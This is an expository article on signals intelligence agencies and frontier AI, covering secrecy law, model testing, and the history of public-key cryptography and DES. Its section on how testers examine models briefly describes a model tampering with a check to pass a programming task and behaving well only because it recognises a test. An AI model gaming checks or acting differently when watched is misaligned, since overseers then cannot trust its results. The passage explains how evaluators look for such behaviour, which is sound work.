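# Signals intelligence agencies as builders and evaluators of frontier AI

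## What signals intelligence agencies do, and how secrecy and AI testing work

A signals intelligence agency intercepts communications and breaks codes for a government, and usually also protects that government's own communications. The best known are the US National Security Agency (NSA) and Britain's Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ). Codebreaking depends on mathematics and computing, so these agencies employ researchers who work in secret on the same problems as researchers at universities and companies. In cryptography, the study of codes and ciphers, secret and public research have coexisted for about fifty years. AI is now in a similar position. In 2026 the US government put the NSA in charge of deciding, by a classified process, which AI models have dangerous hacking ability, while the agency was using such models itself. How this affects safety research, the disclosure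 of incidents and checks by outsiders depends partly on what the agencies are for and how governments keep documents secret, both of which were settled long before AI.

### The agencies and their dual mission

The NSA is part of the US Department of War, the renamed Department of Defense. The NSA's *Mission & Combat Support* describes two lines of work, foreign signals intelligence and cybersecurity, and adds that the agency "enables computer network operations", which means breaking into other people's systems. The agency also sends analysts and linguists to war zones and produces the codes that secure American weapons. It lists "combined defense/offence operations" with other parts of government among the services of its cybersecurity branch, so even its defensive side involves some offence.

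One section of the *Intelligence Services Act 1994* gives Britain's GCHQ both jobs. GCHQ may monitor, make use of or interfere with electronic emissions and the equipment that produces them, and may obtain information from encrypted material. It may do these things only for national security, for the country's economic well-being in relation to people abroad, or against serious crime. It also advises on cryptography and the protection of information, and may give this advice to anyone, including the general public. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a part of GCHQ, provides such advice publicly and helps businesses, public bodies and individuals protect the online services they use.

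The other three members of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, have similar agencies. CSE's *Mandate* lists five roles for Canada's Communications Security Establishment: foreign intelligence, cybersecurity, defensive operations, "active" operations to degrade or disrupt foreign targets, and technical help to the police and the military. ASD's *What we do* sums up the Australian Signals Directorate's work as informing, protecting and disrupting. New Zealand's Government Communications Security Bureau collects intelligence and runs a cyber security centre, but GCSB's *About us* does not list disrupting foreign systems among its functions. The bureau also admits there that it is too small to cover every threat without its partners.

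An agency that both attacks foreign systems and defends domestic ones has what people in the field call a dual mission. The two jobs usually help each other, because people who break into systems know how to secure them, but they conflict over software flaws.

Suppose a GCHQ researcher finds a flaw in a widely sold network router. If GCHQ tells the manufacturer, the manufacturer issues a patch that eventually removes the flaw for everybody, including a foreign ministry whose traffic GCHQ could have read by exploiting it. If GCHQ keeps quiet, it can read that traffic, but every British hospital and bank with the same router stays vulnerable to anyone else who finds the flaw. GCHQ cannot patch only the British routers, because the manufacturer ships the same fix to all its customers, and anyone who compares the old software with the new can work out what changed.

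GCHQ (2018) has said that it does not disclose every flaw it finds. It decides case by case whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for government use, a procedure called an equities process. IPCO, the watchdog that oversees these decisions, writes in *The Equities Process* that the test for keeping a flaw is whether there is "a clear and overriding national security benefit".

The Canadian agency's leadership thinks the same agency should handle both spying and cyber defence. CSE's *Transition binder for the Honourable David McGuinty, Minister of National Defence* (2025), a briefing for an incoming minister, calls the combination Canada's "secret sauce" because what analysts learn from spying improves the advice they give to defenders. The same passage calls the arrangement unique to Canada, which is hard to reconcile with Australia's. In Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws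 Are Kept Secret*, the NCSC argues that if the defenders left GCHQ, the spies would still hunt for flaws, but the defenders would see fewer of them and have less say in what happens to them. SecurityWeek, however, noted that the head of the NCSC, who makes the final decision on disclosure, was also a director of GCHQ, and that a parliamentary committee had heard of "unresolved tensions" from that position. These points can both be right. Which matters more depends on how often the defenders win the internal argument, but the public does not hear about the flaws over which they lose unless those flaws leak.

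### How information becomes secret and stays secret

Classifying information means legally marking it as secret, so that only certain people may see it. In the United States, almost all the rules come from the president rather than Congress, with nuclear weapons information as the main exception. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) is the central text. It sets three levels according to the harm an official expects from a leak: "damage" to national security for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. Britain's levels are Official, Secret and Top Secret.

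Only the president, the vice president, agency heads and officials whom the president designates, and others to whom they delegate the power in writing may classify information for the first time. The official must be able to describe the damage that disclosure would do to national security. The information must also fall into one of eight categories, which include cryptology, scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the "vulnerabilities or capabilities" of systems. A measurement of how well an AI model breaks into computers clearly fits the last of these.

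The government can classify only information that it owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. A company's private test of its own model therefore starts out unclassified, but the same test under a government contract may not. If a contractor or grantee finds something that seems to need classifying, it must send the material to the responsible agency, which has thirty days to decide, and must protect it from the moment of discovery until then.

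The order also limits classification. Officials may not classify information to hide a violation of law, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition, and they may not classify basic scientific research "not clearly related to the national security". Classification is also supposed to end, normally after ten years and in most cases after no more than twenty-five. AI models go out of date within a year, so even a ten-year limit can keep information about a model secret until long after the model is obsolete.

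Most secrets are created when someone reuses material that is already classified. Anyone who copies, extracts or summarises classified material must carry its markings over into the new document, and needs no special authority to do so. Say a cleared engineer writes three pages on how an AI model attacks computers, and one paragraph names a flaw from a Secret list. That paragraph is Secret, so the whole report is marked Secret. If a colleague pastes the paragraph into a slide deck, the deck becomes Secret too, and stays classified for as long as its longest-lived source. The order asks authors to put the secret part into a separate addendum "whenever practicable" so that the rest can circulate, but that wording makes it easy for a busy author not to. A compilation of results can also become classified, even if every fact in it is public, when the facts together reveal something that none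 of them reveals alone.

Most classification decisions are inherited from earlier ones. In 2017, the government counted 58,501 original decisions to classify and 49 million derivative ones, or more than 800 derivative decisions for each original one, as Lauren Harper reports in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (2026). Harper thinks the system classifies by reflex. The agencies' figures since 2017 have been too poor to show whether it has improved.

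Under the Obama administration's order, a person may read a classified document only if they have an official finding of eligibility (usually called a clearance), have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and need to know that particular information. A Top Secret clearance therefore does not give access to all Top Secret files, and a scientist with the right clearance still cannot read a project's files unless their work requires it.

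Compartments sit above the ordinary levels and divide material by subject or source. Much signals intelligence falls under Sensitive Compartmented Information, for which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2008) sets separate eligibility rules. Departments can also create special access programs, which are designed to admit only a few people. The agency that produced a document can mark it for originator control, so recipients may not pass it on without that agency's consent. Without such a mark, one US agency may share a classified document with another if the reader meets the three conditions.

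According to ODNI's *ICD 705 SCIFs*, people may process, store, use or discuss compartmented information only in an accredited secure room or building, known as a SCIF. Ordinary Secret or Top Secret papers do not always need a SCIF, according to a US military standard reproduced by EverySpec, though they still need protection. A clearance is a judgment that a person will not give secrets away, while the facility protects against phones, internet-connected laptops and strangers nearby. A professor with a clearance therefore cannot open a compartmented test result at the university or take notes home, and a colleague without a clearance cannot read the result even inside the SCIF. The nondisclosure agreement for compartmented material also requires the professor to submit any later writing that touches on the subject to the government for prepublication review.

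The order encourages people who lawfully hold classified information to challenge markings they think are wrong, and they can appeal to a panel above the agencies. An outsider can ask an agency to review a document for release but has to describe it, which is difficult for someone who does not know that it exists. British law also restricts disclosure. Under the *Intelligence Services Act 1994*, the director of GCHQ must make sure that the agency discloses nothing beyond what its functions or criminal proceedings require.

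### How testers examine a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. To learn what it can do, testers have to give it tasks and observe the results, because its abilities lie in billions of numbers adjusted during training rather than in program code they could read.

Capability evaluations measure what a model can do. For hacking, testers typically build a small network cut off from the internet, plant a flaw in one of the machines, and hide a string of characters that the model can read only by exploiting the flaw. They give the model a command line and a limit on time or computation. If the model returns the string, it has broken in. They repeat this many times, on easier and harder targets, and report how often the model succeeds. A failure is ambiguous, because the model may lack the skill, may have been given poor tools, or may have refused.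 To rule out refusals, testers want a version of the model that doesn't refuse, which only the developer can supply. Otherwise, a capability evaluation needs little more than the model's outputs.

Tests of safeguards need the product as customers will get it, with all its protections switched on. Those protections include the model's training to refuse, the filters that screen requests and answers, and the monitoring of accounts. In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and record how much effort it takes to extract forbidden help and whether one trick works for every request. Testers get further in the same time if the developer tells them how the filters work and does not ban their accounts.

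Alignment evaluations gather evidence about whether a model pursues the aims its developers intend, including when it is not being watched. A tester might give the model a programming task that it can pass either by solving the problem or by tampering with the check, and see which it does. Outputs alone are weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere, because a model that recognises the test may behave well only because it is being tested. Testers therefore also want the model's written reasoning and its internal states (the numbers the network computes on the way to an answer), in which researchers look for signs that it has noticed the test. Training records can also show whether training rewarded the tampering, or whether the model had seen the test scenario before. The developer usually holds all of this material. If an agency retrains a model on secret data, however, the agency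 holds the training records, and the developer may not be able to see them.

Two civilian bodies do much of this testing for governments. The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the standards agency NIST and was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* records that it has chaired a group on the national security risks of AI models since November 2024, with the NSA among the founding members. By May 2026, the group had participants from more than ten agencies. The British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), is part of the science and technology ministry, tests frontier models and publishes research. Neither body intercepts communications, and both can publish their findings, which signals intelligence agencies usually cannot do. But they depend on those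 agencies for knowledge of what real attackers do.

### Four roles and three questions

An agency can be a user, builder, evaluator or gatekeeper of an AI model. As a user, it runs someone else's model, for instance to translate intercepts or look for flaws. As a builder, it trains a model or retrains an existing one for its own purposes. As an evaluator, it tests models and reports the results. As a gatekeeper, it decides which models need special handling or who gets them first. Applying the label "covered frontier model" under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, June 2026), is one such decision.

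Each role is fairly ordinary on its own, but combining them can create a conflict of interest. An agency that uses a model to break into foreign systems has a reason to want the model to be good at it, and perhaps to want rivals to get the model later. If the same agency also judges how dangerous the model is, outsiders would want to know whether those interests affected its judgment, but they can learn little from a classified test.

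Three questions apply to every case, in both cryptography and AI. The first is whether the research reached the people who could build on it, and how late. The second is who found out when something went wrong, and whether that included the people at risk. The third is who outside the agency had enough access to discover that it was wrong and enough freedom to say so.

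## Public-key cryptography, discovered in secret at GCHQ and again in public

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a key, the secret setting that a cipher uses to scramble and unscramble text, and someone had to deliver it by a safe route. Public-key cryptography removes the need to deliver a secret key. The recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps another key private for decrypting it. Most secure connections on the internet depend on this idea. Researchers at GCHQ worked out the main methods between 1970 and 1976 and kept them secret. Researchers at American universities independently found the same methods from 1976 and published them over the NSA's objections.

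### Ellis's proof that it could be done

James Ellis worked for the Communications-Electronics Security Group, the part of GCHQ that protected the British government's own messages. In the 1960s the armed forces needed a growing number of secure links, each of which required keys. Ellis recalled in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, a memoir he wrote in 1987, that managing the keys was a headache. His colleague Clifford Cocks gives the same motive in *The Growth and Development of Public Key Cryptography* (2008), and adds that people worried about security as the networks grew.

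At first Ellis assumed, like everyone else, that sender and recipient must share a secret, because otherwise the recipient would know no more than an eavesdropper. A 1944 Bell Telephone report by an unnamed author changed his mind. It described protecting a phone call by having the listener add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, but the listener, who knew exactly what had been added, could subtract it and hear the speech. The speaker needed no key. The scheme was impractical, but Ellis saw that it worked because the recipient took part in the encryption.

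Ellis wrote that he asked himself in bed one night whether an ordinary cipher could do the same, and that the proof took him a few minutes. He set it out in *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption* (1970). He reasoned that any cipher machine is equivalent to a table that lists an output for every possible input, so he imagined three such tables, all public. The recipient picks a random number *k*, looks it up in the first table and sends the result, *x*, to the sender. The sender looks up *x* together with the message *p* in the second table and sends back the result, *z*. Ellis arranged the third table so that the recipient can recover *p* by looking up *z* together with *k*. An eavesdropper has *x*, *z* and all three tables, but not *k*. Because the entries are in random order, the eavesdropper can only search them one at a time, and for a 100-bit message there are 2<sup>100</sup>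 entries to search, or about 10<sup>30</sup>.

Nobody could build these tables, because the second would need 2<sup>200</sup> entries, far more than there are atoms in the Earth. Ellis cautioned that he had proved only that such a system could exist, and that the gap between showing a thing to be possible and doing it "can be immense". He and his colleagues had failed to find practical functions to replace the tables, and he hoped the paper would prompt better mathematicians to find some. GCHQ had stamped his typescript SECRET, so few mathematicians could respond.

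### Cocks's scheme in small numbers

Cocks found suitable functions in November 1973 and described them in about a page, in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (1973). The recipient picks two prime numbers and multiplies them. With 7 and 11 the product is *n* = 77, and the recipient sends 77 to the sender without hiding it. (Cocks also required that neither prime divide the other minus one. Here 7 does not divide 10, and 11 does not divide 6.)

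To encrypt the message 2, the sender raises it to the power 77, divides by 77 and keeps only the remainder:

2<sup>77</sup> mod 77 = 18

The sender transmits 18. To get the message back, the recipient needs a second exponent that undoes the first. Remainders of successive powers run in cycles. On division by 7 they repeat at least every 6 steps, and on division by 11 at least every 10, so on division by 77 they repeat every 30, the smallest number that both 6 and 10 divide. The recipient therefore looks for a number that gives one more than a multiple of 30 when multiplied by 77. The number 23 does, since 77 × 23 = 1,771 = 59 × 30 + 1. Raising 2 to the power 77 and then to the power 23 has the same effect as leaving it alone:

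18<sup>23</sup> mod 77 = 2

Cocks's own method needs less arithmetic. He worked with each prime separately. Dividing 18<sup>3</sup> by 11 leaves a remainder of 2, and so does dividing 18<sup>5</sup> by 7. The only number below 77 that fits both results is 2.

An eavesdropper knows 77 and 18. To find the exponent 23 the way the recipient did, the eavesdropper needs the cycle length, 30. That comes from 6 and 10, which come from the factors 7 and 11. Anyone who can factor *n* can therefore repeat the recipient's calculation and read every message. Factoring 77 is trivial, and 77 is so small that the eavesdropper could also encrypt every message from 1 to 76 and see which gives 18. Ellis had already pointed out that this kind of search is always possible, so the numbers have to be large.

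With large numbers the recipient has an enormous advantage. Cocks estimated that the work of encrypting and decrypting grows roughly as the square or cube of the number of digits in *n*, while the work of factoring grows roughly as the fourth root of *n* itself. For a 100-digit number, encrypting or decrypting would take about a million steps and factoring about 10<sup>25</sup>. Mathematicians have since found faster ways to factor, so the numbers used today have several hundred digits.

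### Williamson's key exchange

Malcolm Williamson, another GCHQ mathematician, described a different scheme in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (1974). It works like a box with two padlocks. The sender locks the box and posts it. The recipient adds a second lock and posts it back. The sender removes the first lock and posts the box again, and the recipient removes the second. In Williamson's scheme, locking means raising a number to a power, and the two people can apply and undo their powers in any order.

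Ellis's memoir says only that Williamson thought of his better-known idea, the key exchange, later and wrote it up much later still. Popular histories often date the two ideas to the same year. *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption*, Williamson's paper on the exchange, is dated 10 August 1976. In the exchange, two people agree publicly on a base and a modulus, say 2 and 11. One secretly picks 3 and sends 2<sup>3</sup> = 8. The other secretly picks 4 and sends 2<sup>4</sup> mod 11 (the remainder after dividing by 11), which is 5. Each then raises the number received to their own secret power. The first gets 5<sup>3</sup> mod 11 = 4, and the second gets 8<sup>4</sup> mod 11 = 4. They can use this shared number, which they never sent, as the key for an ordinary cipher. An eavesdropper who sees 8 and 5 would have to work out which powers produced them. This is called the discrete logarithm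 problem, and it becomes very hard when the numbers are large.

### The same ideas in public

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University raised the possibility of public-key cryptography at a conference in June 1976. That November they published *New Directions in Cryptography*, which describes the key exchange. In April 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT produced the scheme now called RSA after their initials. Ellis judged the differences between RSA and Cocks's scheme "superficial". In Cocks's scheme the sender always uses *n* as the exponent, whereas in RSA the recipient can choose a smaller one, so encryption takes less computation.

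| Idea | At GCHQ | In public |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 |
| A practical scheme that relies on factoring | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 |
| Key exchange | Williamson, on paper in August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 |
| Digital signatures | No mention in Ellis's memoir | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 |

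GCHQ kept the work secret for another twenty years. In 1987 Ellis thought it was "now appropriate" to tell the story, because cryptographers may reveal old secrets once nobody gains from keeping them. GCHQ published his memoir only in December 1997, a few weeks after his death. The American cryptographer Matt Blaze, in a mailing-list message headed *secret history of the development of PK crypto* (1997), called the memoir the most interesting paper he had seen in a while. Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*. The NSA later honoured Diffie in a tribute, the Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, which also credits the three men at GCHQ.

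### What each side did with the discovery

Only a handful of people at GCHQ read about the idea. By August 1976 Williamson had come to doubt "the whole theory of non-secret encryption", because he could not prove that his own method was secure. He left the choice of suitable numbers to "someone who knows more number theory than myself". He had also found a trick that seemed to produce more bits of key than the two sides transmitted. He suspected a flaw but could not find one, so he asked his colleagues to look. He knew that mathematicians outside GCHQ were publishing work on how hard such calculations are, but regretted that he lacked the background to follow it.

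Diffie, Hellman and the MIT group could discuss the same worries with anyone. After *Scientific American* described RSA in August 1977, 7,000 people wrote to MIT for the technical report, as Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) recounts in Stanford's alumni magazine. The programme in IACR's *Crypto 81 proceedings*, from an open 1981 conference, includes a discussion of a faster method Adleman had found for computing discrete logarithms, the risk that had troubled Williamson. Public researchers also invented knapsack schemes, which hide a message in the sum of a set of numbers. GCHQ had not anticipated these schemes, and they turned out to be weak. Open research produced bad ciphers as well as good ones, but it also gave people many more chances to tell them apart.

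The clearest difference is the digital signature, a way to prove who wrote a message. Signing simply reverses the scheme above. The owner of the private exponent 23 computes 2<sup>23</sup> mod 77 = 74 and publishes 74 alongside the message 2. Anyone can then check that 74<sup>77</sup> mod 77 = 2, but only someone who knows the private exponent could easily have produced the 74. Cocks's mathematics made this possible in 1973, but his note does not mention it. Even in 1987, Ellis praised RSA's use of the same process in both directions only because it "simplifies the equipment needed".

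The NSA was also slow to see the value. In internal lectures dated July 1981, which the Department of Defense has since released, an NSA lecturer declined to accept public-key cryptography as "a wave of the future". The lecturer objected that the keys were too long, that one transmission error ruined a whole message, and that users could easily be impersonated. Diffie and Hellman had already proposed signatures, which deal with part of the last problem. The lecturer did think the method might one day deliver ordinary keys to small groups of users. People now use it in much this way, but on a larger scale.

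According to O'Reilly's cryptography textbook, secrecy "worked against the inventors" at GCHQ, which is a common view. The usual reply is that GCHQ had neither cheap computers nor a pressing use for the idea. Schneier explains the second point in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*. An army hands out keys through a fixed chain of command, and soldiers seldom need to write securely to strangers. He argues that the British therefore did not see the idea as a solution to key management, and that signatures did not occur to them.

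Schneier is probably right about signatures, but GCHQ's own papers contradict him about keys. Ellis wrote in 1970 that "one very profitable use for such a system would be remote key setting", and he and Cocks both recalled starting from the problem of key management. The point about computers is only partly right. Williamson guessed that a minicomputer of 1976 would need about five minutes for one exchange, which would give the two ends 1,600 bits of key. That is far too slow for encrypting a phone call but much faster than a courier. Williamson also thought that special hardware could reach telegraph speeds quite easily and that GCHQ could build a system with the technology it had. Cost and weak demand may explain why nobody hurried, but not why so few people were allowed to think about the idea. Ellis refused to discuss any applications, so GCHQ may have used it more than the public knows.

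The public lost little time to GCHQ's secrecy. Cocks was less than four years ahead of RSA, and RSA took far longer than that to come into wide use after it was published. In *The NSA Papers* (1992), fifteen years after RSA's invention, the journalist Joe Abernathy called it a "de facto standard" in a question to the NSA. (The agency would not say whether it knew of any weaknesses in RSA, because it did not comment on "nongovernment systems".) If GCHQ had published in 1973, computers would have been just as slow and customers probably just as scarce. But the delay was short only because Diffie, Hellman and the MIT group found the ideas for themselves. GCHQ stayed silent for two decades after they published, and there is no reason to think it would have spoken sooner if nobody else had made the discovery.

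### The attempt to restrain the public researchers

According to an internal NSA history that Corrigan-Gibbs quotes, the agency "regarded the [Diffie-Hellman] technique as classified", although it accepted that Diffie and Hellman had never seen any secret material. Hellman had earlier asked the agency which topics to leave alone, to avoid interfering with its work, but its staff would not tell him.

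In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's work and was about to hold a symposium at Cornell University. Meyer warned that the institute and its authors could face prosecution under arms export laws. Those laws covered technical information as well as equipment, and the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) explains that giving a lecture may count as exporting if foreigners can attend. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters from *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA.

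Stanford's lawyer told Hellman that publication was legal and that the university would defend him, but warned that if he lost, "we can't pay your fine and we can't go to jail for you". The lawyer also advised against letting Hellman's students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, present their own papers, since a long court case would hurt them more than a tenured professor. In October 1977 the two students stood on the stage while Hellman spoke for them, and the government did nothing. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) notes that a Senate committee found Meyer had acted on his own initiative. That may be true, but the students had to decide what to do before the committee made its finding.

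In May 1978 the Justice Department sided with the researchers, advising the president's science adviser that the export rules were unconstitutional where they required scientists to get permission before disclosing cryptographic ideas developed in the private sector. It thought that review before publication might be lawful, given precise rules and safeguards. The opinion remained unpublished until a congressional hearing in February 1980, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, director of the NSA since the summer of 1977, told the committee that he disagreed, "very much so," and did not consider the opinion binding on his agency.

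Patent law gave the NSA a stronger tool. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office must impose secrecy on an invention if a defence agency believes disclosure would harm national security. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device by George Davida, a professor there. Six months later Davida received a secrecy order. He faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed the principles of his invention to anyone but federal agents. The order included no reasons, no end date and no route of appeal. A group of engineers in Seattle, led by Carl Nicolai, received a secrecy order for a cheap voice scrambler they hoped to sell.

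Nicolai's group could not find out who was responsible for their secrecy order. The Patent Office pointed to the Army, but government files later showed that the Army's reviewer had advised against secrecy and that the NSA was responsible, according to Reason's *Data Privacy*. The engineers took their story to *Science*, which ran it in September 1978, and the government lifted the order in October. It had withdrawn Davida's in June, after he protested publicly. Publicity worked in both cases, but the law offered little help. The House committee found that no court had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was appropriate, although thousands were in force at any time. Some people inside the NSA came to see the orders as a mistake. The 1981 lecturer gave "past insistence on patent secrecy for trivial devices" as an example of officials claiming irreparable harm where there was little or none.

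Inman first wanted a law to restrict cryptographic research, modeled on the one for atomic energy, but found no support for it in Congress or the Carter administration. He then took his case to the public, which was unusual for a director of the NSA. In *The NSA Perspective on Telecommunications Protection in the Nongovernmental Sector*, published in the journal *Cryptologia* in 1979, he argued that unrestrained public discussion of cryptology would seriously damage the government's ability to gather intelligence and protect its own secrets.

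Wallerstein gives the reasons for this. Foreign governments might adopt ciphers that the NSA could not break, or learn that their existing ones were weak. Public research might also expose weaknesses in American equipment, which stayed in service for decades. Some machines in use in 1982 dated from shortly after the Second World War, and the NSA was designing others to last until 2030. Hellman replied that businesses and private citizens now needed protection too, and that leaving them without good ciphers also threatened national security. A 1981 report published by NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, made much the same point about the vulnerability of civilian networks.

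Inman later told Corrigan-Gibbs that demand for encryption had grown much more slowly than he expected, so the damage to intelligence was smaller than he had feared. After foreign spies stole designs for the F-35 fighter jet, he said that if he faced the decision again he would ask how quickly researchers could get good ciphers to industry. Hellman came to regret listening to his ego in the heat of the dispute instead of trying to understand both sides.

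The NSA also had some influence over research money. From 1977 the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main civilian funder of basic research, let the agency comment on proposals in cryptography but would not accept objections without reasons. One proposal that the NSA let through was Rivest's, and the resulting grant paid for the work that led to RSA. According to the agency's internal history, the proposal was worded so generally "that the Agency did not spot the threat". In 1980 Inman objected to new proposals from Rivest and Adleman and suggested that they talk to the NSA about funding instead. Adleman feared that his results would end up classified and insisted on a civilian grant. The NSF funded both projects, but Adleman had to agree to submit any results that might need classifying and to wait up to sixty days for a decision. MIT rejected that wording and negotiated its own before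 Rivest's grant came through in 1981.

### Voluntary review and Davida's dissent

In 1980 the American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group to find a compromise. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel, Daniel Schwartz. None obtained a security clearance for the work, so most of them could not check the agency's claims of harm. The House committee remarked that the public members had accepted "on faith" that open cryptography posed threats, though nobody could tell them what the threats were.

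The group rejected compulsory review, partly because it could not judge how much secrecy was needed. It proposed instead that authors voluntarily send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The NSA would reply promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could go to a five-member committee, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser, and could still ignore the outcome. This voluntary system is the closest precedent for the December 2026 request that researchers pause some work in cryptography.

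Davida, a member of the group, cast the only dissenting vote. He argued that nobody could separate basic research from knowledge useful in real systems, that a voluntary scheme might become compulsory, and that the government would cite the group's report to justify further controls. In *Cryptography* (1982), an episode of the public television programme The MacNeil-Lehrer Report, he added that control was futile because the right program could turn any cheap general-purpose computer into a cipher machine, and other countries also made the chips. He was willing to show the NSA his papers, and already did, but he opposed a formal system for doing so.

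Schwartz, who had since left the agency, said on the same programme in April 1982 that authors had submitted about 35 papers. The NSA had blocked none and had agreed minor changes to a few. Later that year Wallerstein counted about 46 papers, two of which the NSA thought had implications for national security. Neither man described the changes, so outsiders could not judge whether they protected anything. When the interviewer asked whether the original versions would have done serious harm, Schwartz said that one could not really judge that, because it is impossible to trace who reads a paper and what they do with it. That is a fair point, but the same difficulty makes it equally hard to show that the reviews were necessary.

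The NSA was also dissatisfied, because it worried that a "blockbuster" paper, one with a radical breakthrough, might get through review, and that this would become more likely as more people entered the field. Review was manageable in 1982 because only a few dozen researchers worked on cryptography, and together they published fewer than 100 papers a year. The scheme lasted about a decade. Inman recalled that it "fell apart" because the uses of cryptography had multiplied, and by then most of the people who needed to publish on it had no particular reason to ask the NSA first.

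## DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, two public standards the NSA helped to judge

The NSA's advice on the ciphers that ordinary people used had a more lasting influence than its quarrels with researchers over papers and patents. The National Bureau of Standards, the civilian body that set American encryption standards, asked for that advice. The bureau, which later became NIST and now houses CAISI, had few cryptographers and could not publish much of what the NSA told it. In the 1970s this arrangement produced the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher with suspicious-looking tables that turned out to make it stronger. In 2006 it produced a standard containing Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that very probably had a trapdoor, meaning secret knowledge that lets its holder defeat the security. Both times, outsiders were given the NSA's assurance but no explanation of the numbers in the design.

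### A standard cipher and two complaints about it

In 1973 and 1974 the bureau invited designs for a single cipher to protect all the government's unclassified data. IBM already had a candidate because a bank had asked it to protect the messages between the bank's cash machines and its central computer. A thief who tapped an unprotected line could record the message that authorised a payment and replay it until the machine was empty. The bureau consulted the NSA, judged IBM's cipher the best entry, and adopted it in 1977.

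DES encrypts 64 bits at a time with a 56-bit key. It splits each block into two halves and puts them through sixteen rounds. Each round combines one half with part of the key, passes the result through eight small lookup tables called S-boxes, shuffles the output, and mixes it into the other half. Each S-box turns six bits into four. The rest of the cipher is simple enough to undo with algebra, so DES's strength depends on the S-boxes.

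The bureau published the whole cipher but not the reasons for the numbers in the S-boxes. In 1976 a group that included Hellman, Diffie, Merkle and Pohlig found several regularities in them, but outsiders could not tell whether these protected the cipher or were traces of a trapdoor. That September the bureau held a workshop on the cipher's mathematics, which Branstad, Gait and Katzke wrote up. Attendees thought the cipher sound but complained that they could not assess it fully without IBM's design rules. IBM replied that the NSA's tests had turned up sensitive information, and that the NSA had asked it not to discuss this publicly.

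The other complaint was that DES's 56-bit key was too short. Lucifer, the IBM cipher from which DES descended, had a 128-bit key. There are 2<sup>56</sup> possible 56-bit keys, about 7 × 10<sup>16</sup>, and each bit removed from a key halves the number an attacker has to try.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence investigated both complaints. Its full study is classified, but its four-page *Unclassified Summary* (1978) reports that the NSA had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient", had helped indirectly with the S-boxes, and had certified that it knew of no mathematical weakness in DES. The summary also concludes that the NSA had not tampered with the design and that IBM had made all the decisions. The committee said it could not settle the scientific argument about key size, but reported that most of the scientists it consulted thought DES would be safe for at least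 five to ten years.

The NSA's internal history, declassified much later, describes a closer partnership. The agency gave IBM's Walter Tuchman a clearance and worked with him on the design. It pressed for a 48-bit key, while IBM wanted 64 bits, and they settled on 56. The committee's summary is compatible with this account, but a reader in 1978 would have been unlikely to infer the partnership from it.

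### How differential cryptanalysis works

The S-boxes protected DES against differential cryptanalysis, an attack that the public did not yet know about. The attacker gets the target machine to encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, and studies how the difference changes through the cipher.

The attack exploits how DES mixes in the key. DES uses an operation called XOR, which compares two strings of bits and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. Suppose the bits 010011 from one message and 100111 from another are about to enter the same S-box. Their difference, found by XORing them, is 110100. The cipher first XORs each string with the same six secret key bits, say 101010, which turns them into 111001 and 001101. These also differ by 110100. The key changes both inputs but not their difference, so the attacker knows the difference without knowing the key.

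An S-box does change the difference, but unevenly. For the first S-box in DES, 32 pairs of inputs differ by 110100. Eight of the sixteen possible output differences never occur for these pairs, while 0010 occurs eight times. An even spread would produce each difference twice. An attacker who guesses 0010 is therefore right a quarter of the time.

The attacker then chains such predictions from round to round. The best chain for DES starts with a difference that enters three neighbouring S-boxes and can come out as no difference. The chances for the three boxes are 7/32, 4/32 and 5/32, which multiply to about 1 in 234. The next round then has no difference to process, so its outcome is certain and the chance for the two rounds together is still about 1 in 234. Repeating this six times lowers the chance to about 1 in 2<sup>47</sup>.

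When a pair does follow the chain to the end, the attacker can use it to narrow down part of the key. The attacker knows the differences that went into and came out of the S-boxes in the last round, and only a few inputs fit both. The ciphertext shows what those inputs were before the key was mixed in. XORing these earlier values with the possible inputs gives a short list of candidates for the key bits, which the attacker tests by encrypting a known message.

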